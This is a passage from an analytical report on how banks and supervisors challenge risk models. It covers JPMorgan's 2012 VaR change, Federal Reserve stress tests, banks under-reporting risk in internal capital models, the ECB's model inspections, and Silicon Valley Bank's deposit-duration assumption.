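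But this calculation generously assumes that the error was already there when the CIO ran its tests, which nobody knows, and that the bank measured the portfolio's losses correctly. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the CIO's valuation control group, which was supposed to check the traders' prices, was ineffective and that this helped to hide losses in the first quarter. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for that quarter by $459 million because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations. If traders understate their losses, a back-test will compare a low forecast with low losses, and the model will pass.

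### The loss and the penalties

On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed that it had lost more than $2 billion, and Dimon called the new model "inadequate". The bank went back to the old model. Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the switch raised the CIO's VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank had published the lower figure in April without telling investors that it had changed the model. By the end of the year the losses had reached at least $6.2 billion.

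In January 2013 the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank, and the Federal Reserve issued another against its parent company. Neither order carried a fine (Associated Press, 2013). The OCC found, among other things, that model risk management had been inadequate to control some of the bank's market-risk and price-risk models. It based its order on "unsafe or unsound practices" and violations of law, so the non-binding status of SR 11-7 did not protect the bank.

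In September 2013, the OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million, the Federal Reserve and the SEC fined it $200 million each, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £138 million, about $920 million in total. The US derivatives regulator added $100 million in October. These penalties covered bad governance, unreliable valuations and misleading financial reports as well as the model, and no regulator set a separate fine for the model. US prosecutors also charged two of the traders with hiding losses, but dropped the charges in 2017.

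Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, left the bank in May 2012 and offered to give back two years' pay. The board halved Dimon's pay for the year. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the office went back to its core work of managing the bank's assets and liabilities, and the investment bank took over most of the credit portfolio. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reported in July 2012 that the bank had reviewed all its market VaR models. When the bank changed the formula for this portfolio again in 2013, Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* counted at least four models since January 2012.

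### Who could have stopped it

Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. In the CIO, almost every incentive favoured a lower VaR estimate. The traders wanted room for their positions, the managers wanted to end an embarrassing breach, and the model's developer worked for a trader. Other banks can face similar incentives. Begley points out in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* that any bank close to a binding capital requirement has a strong reason to under-report its risk.

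The CIO had its own risk managers, who should have had the opposite incentive. But according to CFO's summary of the task force report, some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and the CIO's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. The task force concluded that the risk managers had been too passive and had seen themselves mainly as consumers of the model.

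The Model Review Group had no known stake in the result. It was reasonably competent, since it noticed the manual spreadsheets before approving the model and correctly predicted that they would lead to errors. But it apparently did not check their formulas. A reviewer who rebuilt the calculation independently, as the OCC had suggested in 2000, would very likely have found the wrong divisor.

The group's influence is harder to judge. It had the formal power to block the model by refusing its approval. Yet it let the CIO start with a process that the group considered unreliable, in return for a promise of later improvements. Once the CIO had the lower VaR, it had little reason to hurry with the automation, and the group had given up its best means of insisting on it. A rule that approval lapsed automatically after 60 days, with the old model taking over again, would have made delay a problem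 for the CIO instead of the reviewers.

Dimon and his senior risk staff could also have stopped the change. They knew that the CIO had broken its limit and that a new model would bring it back under, which should have prompted them to ask why. The OCC could have asked too. According to the Senate report, the bank disclosed the breach and the new model in routine reports to the agency, but OCC examiners did not follow up. The subcommittee thought that the bank should have obtained the OCC's approval for the model and had not.

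### How much the model mattered

Many people think this account blames the model too much, since the loss came from positions that people chose. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed the CIO's poor judgement and execution, and scrutiny that had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity. The trade magazine Risk summarised the final report similarly in *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, attributing the loss to a misguided plan to cut risk-weighted assets and a series of management failures. In May 2012, experts quoted in the magazine's *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate* had already disagreed about whether VaR contributed to the loss.

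The best evidence that a correct VaR might not have changed anyone's mind is that the Chief Investment Office (CIO) disregarded other accurate warnings. According to the Senate report, the CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and it mostly ignored the breaches or had the limits raised. In early 2012, another of the bank's models, which estimated losses over a year, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. The CIO's senior market risk manager dismissed the figures as "garbage", but they were very close to the eventual loss.

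VaR was also the wrong measure of how much the portfolio could lose. On 10 April, just after newspapers first reported on Iksil's trades, the portfolio lost about $400 million in a single day. That was six times the new model's VaR of late January and three times the old model's. The traders held so much of the market that they could not sell without driving prices against themselves, and neither model allowed for this.

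Kregel, an economist who wrote a reply to the Senate report, offers a different explanation. He thinks the bank had probably become too large and complex for its managers to know the true condition of the portfolio, and too large to regulate. This may explain some of the managers' misleading statements in April, but not what happened in January, when they only needed to know that a unit was over its limit and that a new model would soon bring it back under.

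The new model probably mattered most because it affected the bankwide VaR limit. The CIO could deal with many of its other breaches internally, but breaches of that limit went to the chief executive for approval. Under the old model, the CIO's VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, more than a third above the CIO's own limit. If the bank had kept that model, the CIO would have had to cut its positions in February, before most of the portfolio's growth, or keep asking senior managers for permission to exceed the limit. Dimon had already approved one increase and might have approved others. But the new model made further requests unnecessary, and each one would have given someone outside the CIO a reason to ask what the traders were doing. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes the OCC's conclusion that the risks and the losses grew "without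 sufficiently effective intervention by the bank's control groups".

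## Stress-test models at the banks and at the Federal Reserve

A stress test covers a whole bank through a severe recession, whereas JPMorgan's VaR model covered one office's portfolio over a single day. Large US banks test themselves with in-house models, and the Federal Reserve tests the same banks with models its own staff build. So the Federal Reserve has had to judge the banks' model controls while also running its own models.

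### How the tests work

In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve led a stress test of the 19 largest US banking groups, and ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the tests annual. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical recession, and models estimate its effect on each bank. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applied to 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

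Separate models project a bank's revenue, its losses on each type of loan, its trading losses and the size of its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve combines these projections into a capital ratio, which is the bank's capital divided by its assets, usually weighted for risk. If a bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets loses $4 billion and those assets stay the same, its ratio falls from 10% to 6%.

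The banks' own tests usually gave milder results than the Federal Reserve's. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) found that, on average, the banks' tests for 2013 to 2015 left their capital ratios 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher. Modellers can honestly disagree by that much, but the banks also had a reason to be lenient, because the Federal Reserve required them to stay above the minimum ratios in their own tests as well as in its tests. A bank that wrote a harsher scenario or chose a more pessimistic model was more likely to fail its own test. GAO pointed out that a bank could soften its test through subtle choices that would not look like manipulation, and recommended that the Federal Reserve stop using the banks' tests to decide whether they passed. The Federal Reserve replied that it was already considering this.

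### Objections to capital plans

From 2011 the largest banks also submitted annual capital plans, which set out the dividends and share buybacks they wanted to make. The Federal Reserve could object to a plan if the bank would have too little capital in a recession. Under its *Amendments to the Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules*, it could also object on qualitative grounds, including unresolved supervisory issues and concerns about the plan's assumptions. Its *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* lists six areas that examiners looked at: governance, risk management, internal controls, capital policies, scenario design and projection methods.

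A bank with plenty of capital could therefore lose permission to raise its dividend because its models were unreliable. The rule on capital plans was binding, unlike SR 11-7, and the objections were public, unlike ordinary examination findings.

In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan, even though the bank's capital had stayed above the minimum in the stress test. It said Citigroup could not adequately project its revenue and losses under stress for material parts of its global operations, and that its internal scenarios did not reflect its full range of business. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before. Citigroup had to give up a planned dividend increase and a $6.4 billion buyback. In June 2018 the Federal Reserve objected to the capital plan of Deutsche Bank's US holding company, citing material weaknesses in the company's data and controls and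 in the methods and assumptions it used to forecast revenue and losses.

The published reasons were brief and do not show whether Citigroup's validators missed the faults in its projections or found them and were ignored. GAO complained in 2016 that the Federal Reserve had not disclosed enough about its objections for outsiders to understand them or hold it accountable.

In December 2015 the Federal Reserve (2015) issued SR 15-18, which brought together its expectations for capital planning at the largest and most complex banks. It built on SR 11-7 and asked these banks to validate their capital-planning models independently or otherwise subject them to effective challenge. It also asked them to keep an inventory of every estimation method that contributed to their capital-planning results, including models that only supplied inputs to other models.

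The Federal Reserve also warned that a model built for everyday business might not work under stress. A credit-card loss model can perform well for years without having to forecast losses at 10% unemployment. The Federal Reserve told banks to adjust a model's output if they found a weakness that would make them materially understate their need for capital. This instruction covered only errors that made capital needs look too small, which business units have little reason to report. In 2021 the Federal Reserve narrowed SR 15-18 to the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

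By then the Federal Reserve had mostly dropped the qualitative objection. It did so in 2017 for large banks with simpler businesses, to reduce their burden, and in March 2019 for most of the others, because their capital planning had improved. A few banks that were newer to the tests remained subject to it for longer. There is some support for the claim that planning had improved, since the number of qualitative objections fell from four in 2014 to one in 2018. But the banks may have improved because an objection was public and expensive. After 2019 examiners could still criticise a bank's capital planning, but for most large banks they had lost their most visible sanction.

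### GAO's review of the Federal Reserve's models

GAO also examined the Federal Reserve's own models, using SR 11-7 as its standard. It interviewed staff and studied the documents and validation reports of four of the eleven modelling teams. A year earlier, the Federal Reserve's inspector general had reviewed how the agency validated its models.

The Federal Reserve had many of the arrangements it expected of banks. Its validators were independent of the developers and ranked the faults they found by severity. Until 2016 most of them were volunteers from elsewhere in the Federal Reserve System, who left their usual jobs for about eight weeks to review the models and returned for three more weeks to check changes. The modelling teams generally fixed at least the most serious faults. But a group of senior managers could postpone a fix, with the director of supervision's approval, if it required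 a major redesign, data was lacking or other work took priority.

When the 2015 models went into use, 24 high-risk findings were still open, either because the teams had not dealt with them or because nobody had yet validated the changes. Another 71 lower-risk findings had gone unaddressed for at least a year. The Federal Reserve had to produce results every year, so validators who found a serious fault late in the cycle faced a deadline. The director could also allow a team to use a model that the validators had not approved. Unlike JPMorgan's reviewers, who had accepted a promise of later improvements, the Federal Reserve's validators had recorded their objections, but their superiors could go ahead anyway.

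The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) found that the Federal Reserve's model inventory lacked items that banks were asked to record under SR 11-7. Only a few people had the skills to review some of the models. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's own validators had also reviewed how it governed its models and, in GAO's summary, found "fundamental weaknesses in key areas".

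GAO mainly criticized the Federal Reserve for checking its models one at a time while basing decisions on their combined result. Federal Reserve staff answered that the system was largely additive, so testing each component would capture its effect on the whole. GAO disagreed because some models affect both a bank's capital and its assets, and the capital ratio divides one by the other, so the effects don't simply add up.

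A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a capital ratio of 10%. A $4 billion trading loss alone would lower the ratio by 4 points, to 6%. Growth in assets to $120 billion alone would lower it by 1.7 points, to 8.3%. Subtracting both declines from 10% gives 4.3%, but the actual ratio if both happen is $6 billion divided by $120 billion, or 5%. If the minimum is 4.5%, the bank passes, but adding the separate effects would wrongly show it failing.

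Almost every other model depended on the one that projected the size of each bank's balance sheet. In 2014 the validators recommended testing how much that model's assumptions about market share and asset mix affected the final capital ratios, but the modelling team had not done so by July 2016. Staff explained that the assumptions implemented a policy decision. GAO reasonably replied that the Federal Reserve could still test the consequences of its policy.

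The Federal Reserve also had not decided how much error it would accept. One team said the difference between actual and predicted default rates, 0.1 percentage points, was small. But the default rate was about 0.8%, so the error was about 12% of the rate. Nobody had worked out whether an error of that size could change a bank's result.

GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve apply its modelling principles to the whole system of models, document how the models interact, and test how uncertain the final ratios were. It also recommended that staff report this uncertainty to the governors, who run the agency, and that the governors set limits on how much they would tolerate. The Federal Reserve generally agreed. More than three years later, GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations* reported that the agency had started some projects but had not fully carried out the recommendations.

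In American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes*, a partner at the consultancy PwC called GAO's recommendations "really tweaks". GAO did not find any bank's result to be wrong, but Fed staff could not tell the governors how wrong the results might be, and the governors used them to decide whether banks could pay dividends. In SR 15-18, the Fed had asked banks' directors to take this kind of uncertainty into account.

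### The decision to publish the models

For years the Federal Reserve described its models only in broad terms, so outsiders could not easily reproduce the results. Banks objected more strongly as the tests came to determine their "stress capital buffer", the extra capital each bank must hold based on how far its capital falls in the test. In December 2024 industry groups sued. They argued that the secrecy violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. In a joint motion to suspend the case, the Federal Reserve said it intended to disclose the models.

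The Federal Reserve published its stress-test models for comment in October 2025 and proposed to seek comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to the models. While it considered the responses, it ran the 2026 test with mostly the same models as in 2025 and kept the banks' existing capital buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, said that waiting to change the buffers would let the Fed correct any deficiencies the public found in the models.

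The governors approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules made the annual comment process permanent, and the Federal Reserve will now average a bank's two most recent results when it sets the buffer. If a bank's capital falls by 3 points in one test and 5 points in the next, the Federal Reserve will count a fall of 4 points. Averaging makes the requirement steadier, but only half of a sudden deterioration shows up in the first year.

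### Would disclosure improve the tests?

Part of the case for disclosure is that the Federal Reserve's internal challenge had not been strong enough. Its validators found serious faults but could not always get them fixed, whereas outside critics can publish without the director's permission. Stephen Miran, another governor, supported the proposal because the test had "not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide" (quoted in American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). There is already some evidence that outsiders can have an effect, since two provisions of the final rules came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

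Secrecy also caused problems for banks. Officials at several banks told GAO that they could not work out why they had done badly in the Federal Reserve's test, and so could not deal with the cause. Some thought that banks might hold extra capital as a precaution. A test that a bank cannot interpret does little to improve its risk management, even if supervisors have little reason to object to some extra capital.

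Michael Barr, formerly in charge of supervision, opposed the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted less conservative models, "gaming by banks" and an exercise that would give "illusory comfort". As a hypothetical example of gaming, suppose the Federal Reserve's model predicts that hotel loans will lose 5% in a recession and office loans 6%, but the true figures are 8% and 5%. If a bank that can see the model moves $20 billion from office loans to hotel loans, its projected losses fall by $200 million, while its true losses in a recession rise by $600 million.

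The best evidence that banks would do this is GAO's earlier finding that, under other capital rules, banks could rearrange their portfolios to reduce required capital without reducing risk. The mildness of the banks' own stress tests is weaker evidence, since it may partly reflect honest disagreement. Secrecy could not prevent gaming entirely, because the Federal Reserve published enough about its results for banks to make some guesses about the models, but banks that have the equations don't need to guess.

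Federal Reserve staff also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the official models instead of building ones that suit their own risks. In the example, every bank would then underestimate the risk of hotel loans, and the agreement between their in-house tests and the Federal Reserve's would not show that the results were right. It is too early to tell whether banks will do this. Some bank officials told GAO that they understood why the Federal Reserve limited disclosure.

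Barr thought that the need to consult would also make the tests stagnate. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he cited the decision to leave the buffers at "outdated levels" as proof that this was already happening. A freeze during the first round of comments is limited evidence of how the permanent process will work. Still, if a new risk appears in the autumn, the Federal Reserve may now have to choose between consulting on a model change and getting it into the next test.

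The commenters' incentives may matter more than the delay. Banks know these portfolios well and have the resources to study the models closely, so they are competent challengers, and the lawsuit showed that they have influence. But like traders who complain only when VaR is too high, banks will mostly report errors that overstate their losses, so the Federal Reserve's models could become more lenient over time. Academics and public-interest groups can now look for errors that understate losses, but they have less money at stake and fewer staff.

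According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), Barr instead suggested reducing gaming by separating the capital buffers from the test results and setting standard buffers by regulation, with additional requirements for particular banks where needed. Banks would then have much less reason to shape their portfolios to the models or to press for lenient models.

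## Capital models that banks have reason to bias

A bank that can see the Federal Reserve's stress-test models may adjust its portfolio to suit them. Many large banks have a simpler option under international capital rules, which let them use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans and trades. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital. Shareholders usually like this because the same profit on less of their money is a higher return.

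Capital models are the hardest test of in-house modelling because the whole bank gains when they understate risk, including the senior managers to whom a validator would complain. JPMorgan's faulty VaR model of 2012, by contrast, mainly helped one office, and managers elsewhere in the bank had some reason to object to it.

### One loan and two default probabilities

The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on international capital standards, issued its first standard in 1988. It gave ordinary corporate loans a risk weight of 100%, so a $10 million loan added $10 million to a bank's risk-weighted assets however sound the borrower was. A bank could charge a riskier borrower more interest without holding more capital, which encouraged risky lending. Under Basel II, from 2007, a bank could calculate the weights from its own models with its supervisor's permission.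 It would estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if the borrower did.

Suppose a bank makes a three-year loan of $10 million and expects to lose 35% of it if the borrower defaults. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, show that the loan's risk weight is about 90% if the bank estimates the probability of default at 1.5%, and about 75% if it estimates 0.8%. If the bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs about $720,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second. The lower estimate therefore cuts the capital required for the same loan by a sixth.

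Nobody can tell from one loan which estimate of default risk is right, since the borrower either defaults or doesn't. A large portfolio is not much easier to judge, because borrowers tend to default together, so a forecast that is far too low can still pass a back-test. Economists have therefore looked for bias by comparing banks' estimates with each other and by testing whether estimates are lowest where a low estimate benefits the bank most.

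### Default estimates for the same borrower

Germany's introduction of Basel II made a good test possible. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time over several years. In the meantime, a bank would report default estimates for two groups of loans, but its estimates affected the capital requirement for only one group.

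The economists used the central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012 to find companies that had borrowed in both ways. A manufacturer, for example, might have one loan from a bank whose model for such companies has been approved and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the probability that the manufacturer will default in the next year, so their estimates should be about equal. For the same company in the same year, the estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

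The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital they needed for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This is a rough calculation, and a recession early in the period could have made defaults unusually common. But the estimates were too low in every year, including the recovery, and the same banks' estimates did not have this downward bias where they had no effect on capital.

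Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a similar pattern in the United States. Banks that share a large loan, called a syndicated loan, report their separate estimates of its risk to supervisors. The economists compared 15 banks' estimates on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's default estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

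A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower tended to report a default probability 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third. The published version of the study, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), also concludes that banks with less capital report lower estimates, particularly for large, risky and opaque loans.

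The American study compares each bank's estimates with those of its peers, not with actual defaults as the German study does. If every bank understated a borrower's risk by the same amount, the study would find no bias. Some of the banks were also still running their models in parallel with the old rules, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. They still had reason to develop models that would keep those requirements low later.

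### The count of VaR exceptions

Banks also use in-house VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. Supervisors can check these more easily than default models, because a trading desk makes a new profit or loss every day. Under the Basel rules, supervisors count "exceptions", the days on which a bank loses more than its VaR. A correct 99% VaR should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

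A bank with up to four exceptions was in the green zone, and its capital requirement was usually three times its average ten-day VaR. With five to nine, it was in the yellow zone, where supervisors examined the model more closely and raised the multiplier. With ten or more, it was in the red zone, where the multiplier was four and supervisors could withdraw permission to use the model. A correct model stays in the green zone in about 89% of years.

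The penalty may be too small to discourage a modest understatement. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million of capital, but it reports $88 million and holds $264 million. If its profits are normally distributed, it will average about five exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and will still finish in the green zone in about 44% of years. With exactly five exceptions, the multiplier rises to 3.4 and the requirement to about $300 million, which the bank should have held from the start. More exceptions raise the requirement further, but until the multiplier rises the bank holds $36 million less capital than it should, perhaps when capital is hard to raise.

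Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks respond to this incentive, using 497 quarterly observations from the VaR reports of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but only 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009.

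The exceptions were concentrated at banks short of capital. When a bank's equity-to-assets ratio fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The economists estimate that such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20%. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so greater risk-taking alone would not produce more exceptions. But the result depends heavily on the crisis years. Without them, and with controls for differences between banks and between quarters, the effect of capital is indistinguishable from zero.

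### Other explanations for low estimates

Banks' risk estimates can differ for honest reasons: their customers may really be safer, their records may cover different years, or their modellers may prefer different methods. The studies deal best with differences in customers, because the two studies of loans compare estimates for the same company at the same time, and a company has only one probability of default in a given year. This is especially clear in Germany, where a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them. The share of a loan lost after a default can really differ between banks, since some are better at recovering their money, so Plosser and Santos concentrate on the default probability.

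Differences in data are harder to rule out. A bank whose records begin after the last recession will underestimate defaults without meaning to. But this should make its estimates consistently low. Plosser and Santos found instead that the same bank's estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio was lower. In Germany, banks were supposed to start with the models that performed well and had enough data. The approved models should therefore have been more accurate than the others, but they were less accurate.

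Poor modelling could also explain some of the gap. Plosser and Santos answer that incompetent modellers make mistakes in both directions, but this is not quite convincing, because a common mistake such as ignoring bad years always lowers the estimate. The interest rates that banks charged are better evidence. German banks charged higher rates on the loans for which they reported lower risk weights, so someone in the bank seems to have understood the risk. In the American study, default estimates explained less of the price of a loan at banks with little capital, which suggests that those banks left things they knew out of their estimates.

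The effect in the American study was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, for which outside ratings leave a bank less discretion. The German gap was larger at banks with less capital to spare and under the advanced rules, which let banks estimate more of the inputs. Optimism about losses could lead a bank both to hold little capital and to report little risk, but it would not explain the American finding and would not easily explain the German one. Plosser and Santos also checked whether the link with capital arose because banks chose to join the syndicated loans they were most optimistic about. They looked at newly made loans that a bank had arranged itself, where it had other reasons to take part, and found an even stronger link.

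The VaR study is weaker on this point. Its results could reflect banks that were badly prepared for the crisis and badly hurt by it. Begley and his colleagues dropped 2007, when the models would have been most out of date, and the result held. They also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones, reasoning that a bank already facing extra scrutiny has less to lose from another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions over three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, while those with three or fewer averaged 0.28. But the first group had only 24 observations, and a bank with many past exceptions may simply have a bad model.

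None of this proves that anyone falsified a number, and Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their existing estimates when German loans moved to the new rules. The understatement was worst in loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new rules influenced the many judgements behind each new estimate.

This kind of bias is hard for a validator to challenge because a modeller has to choose a simulation method and how many years of data to use, and several choices are usually defensible. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that such choices systematically affected banks' reported trading risk and that banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. A validator who examines one choice at a time may accept them all. Recording how much each choice raises or lowers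 required capital would help, because honest choices should not nearly all lower it.

### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2016 it began inspecting their capital models, partly because outsiders suspected that differences in the models' results had little to do with risk. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They covered nearly all the models for trading risk, along with loan models chosen because they were especially important or their performance was in doubt.

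The ECB's investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. Two-thirds of the investigations into models for households and small businesses produced a severe finding about default probabilities. The ECB estimated that its corrections would raise the risk-weighted assets calculated with the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need €22 billion more capital. Their core capital ratios would fall by 0.71 percentage points on average.

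Inspectors found that several banks made an innocent-looking mistake in calculating average default rates, which can reduce the capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules told banks to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Some banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers, which gives 2.7% because the recent years, when default rates were lower, have more borrowers and so count for more. Others included customers who owed the bank nothing and were unlikely to default.

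These could be honest misreadings. The ECB attributes some of the findings to unclear rules, or to national supervisors who had interpreted them differently. Still, a bank has little reason to question a misreading that saves it money.

The ECB (2021) announced that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated", but the 12% increase does not measure their bias. The ECB imposed extra capital where a fault understated the requirement and had no equivalent measure for faults that overstated it, so the corrections were likely to push the total up. The estimate also leaves out most of the changes that the banks still had to make. For trading risk, the ECB reset the VaR multipliers of 30 banks according to the quality of their models. The multiplier rose at half of the banks and fell at eight.

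The review had two advantages over a bank's own validators in challenging models. Its inspectors could compare dozens of banks, so they could recognise when a calculation that favoured a bank was also unusual. They also had more influence. The ECB usually gave a bank a year or more to repair a model, but if the fault understated required capital, it imposed extra capital immediately and kept it in place until it had confirmed the repair. A bank that was late with such a repair therefore had to hold the extra capital for longer, whereas JPMorgan's traders had faced no financial penalty for delay.

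Some banks improved their models, withdrew requests for changes or went back to simpler methods before the inspectors arrived, so the threat of a competent inspection evidently had some effect by itself. These early corrections also suggest that the banks' own validators had either missed the problems or failed to get them fixed. A separate part of the review looked at how banks managed their models, and the organisation and work of the validators was among the most common subjects of its findings.

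### Limiting what a model can save

Inspections on this scale took more than four years, and banks keep changing their models. A supervisor can also make bias less profitable. In December 2017 the Basel Committee decided that banks should no longer use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk, such as fraud or system failures. It also barred them from using their own estimates of how much they would lose when a borrower defaults, for some kinds of loan with few past defaults. The ECB's inspectors later had some of their most serious doubts about models in this area.

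The committee's broadest limit is the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights that apply to banks without models. The total it uses cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, it must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion, and lowering the models' estimate to €55 billion would not reduce that requirement.

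A bank can still gain by understating its risk if its estimate stays above the floor. If an honest estimate would be €90 billion and the bank reports €75 billion, it saves €1.2 billion of capital and the floor has no effect. If a careful lender's accurate estimate is €60 billion, the floor makes it hold more capital than its risks justify. Such a bank has less reason to look for safe borrowers, which is the problem Basel II was meant to solve.

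Behn and colleagues think their results support limits on banks' discretion and possibly simpler rules. They did not try to weigh the harm from understated risk against the models' benefits, such as more lending. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. The case for a floor seems strongest where defaults are rare, because a validator has little evidence to contradict a convenient estimate.

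Supervisors could also make more use of comparisons between banks. Begley and colleagues suggest judging a bank's exceptions against the average for all banks in the same quarter, which would help to distinguish flawed models from poor market conditions. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report, which would bring their estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

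On 19 March 2026, US federal agencies proposed changes to capital requirements for banks of every size, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's blog. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had already stopped large US banks from using their loan models to get below the standard capital requirement. They had to calculate their requirements with the standard weights as well and meet whichever was higher. VaR models fed into both calculations, so banks still had the same reason to understate their trading risk.

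## Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model

A bank can want a low estimate of risk even when no capital requirement depends on it. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) used an in-house model to estimate how much value it would lose if interest rates rose, and compared the result with its own limits. The estimate had exceeded those limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, eleven months before it failed, SVB changed an assumption in the model, which lowered the estimate without changing the bank's assets or debts.

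Government examiners had seen the breaches and heard about the new assumption three months before the bank adopted it. The case therefore tests whether the supervisor had influence, one of the three conditions for effective challenge.

### How the life of a deposit affects the loss

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. SVB put much of this money into government-backed mortgage bonds, most of which would not mature for at least ten years. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but fixed-rate bonds lose value when market rates rise. At the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2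 years, which means they would lose about 6.2% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was Silicon Valley Bank's parent company) describes two ways to measure interest-rate risk. A bank can forecast its net interest income, which is the interest it earns minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year. It can also calculate its economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of what it expects to receive on its assets minus the present value of what it expects to pay on its deposits and other debts. The bank then recalculates EVE with interest rates one or two percentage points higher to see how far it falls.

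Unlike a bond, a current-account deposit has no repayment date, so the customer can withdraw it tomorrow or leave it for ten years. If the money stays and the bank pays little interest on it, the deposit becomes more valuable to the bank as rates rise, because replacing it would cost more. This gain offsets part of the loss that higher rates cause on the bank's bonds. The longer the bank assumes customers will stay, the larger the gain it calculates.

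A hypothetical bank has $200 billion of assets, $180 billion of deposits and $20 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of 4, so a two-percentage-point rise in rates lowers their value by 200 × 4 × 2% = $16 billion. If the deposits have a duration of 1, they offset 180 × 1 × 2% = $3.6 billion, and the net loss is $12.4 billion, or 62% of equity. If the bank instead assumes a duration of 3, the deposits offset $10.8 billion and the net loss is $5.2 billion, or 26% of equity. If the bank's limit is 30% of equity, the new assumption turns a serious breach into compliance, although the bank's bonds and customers are the same.

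To reduce the loss to 26% without changing the assumption, the bank would have to shorten the duration of its assets from 4 to 2.2 by selling long bonds or buying hedges. Either would probably reduce its profits, while changing the assumption costs almost nothing.

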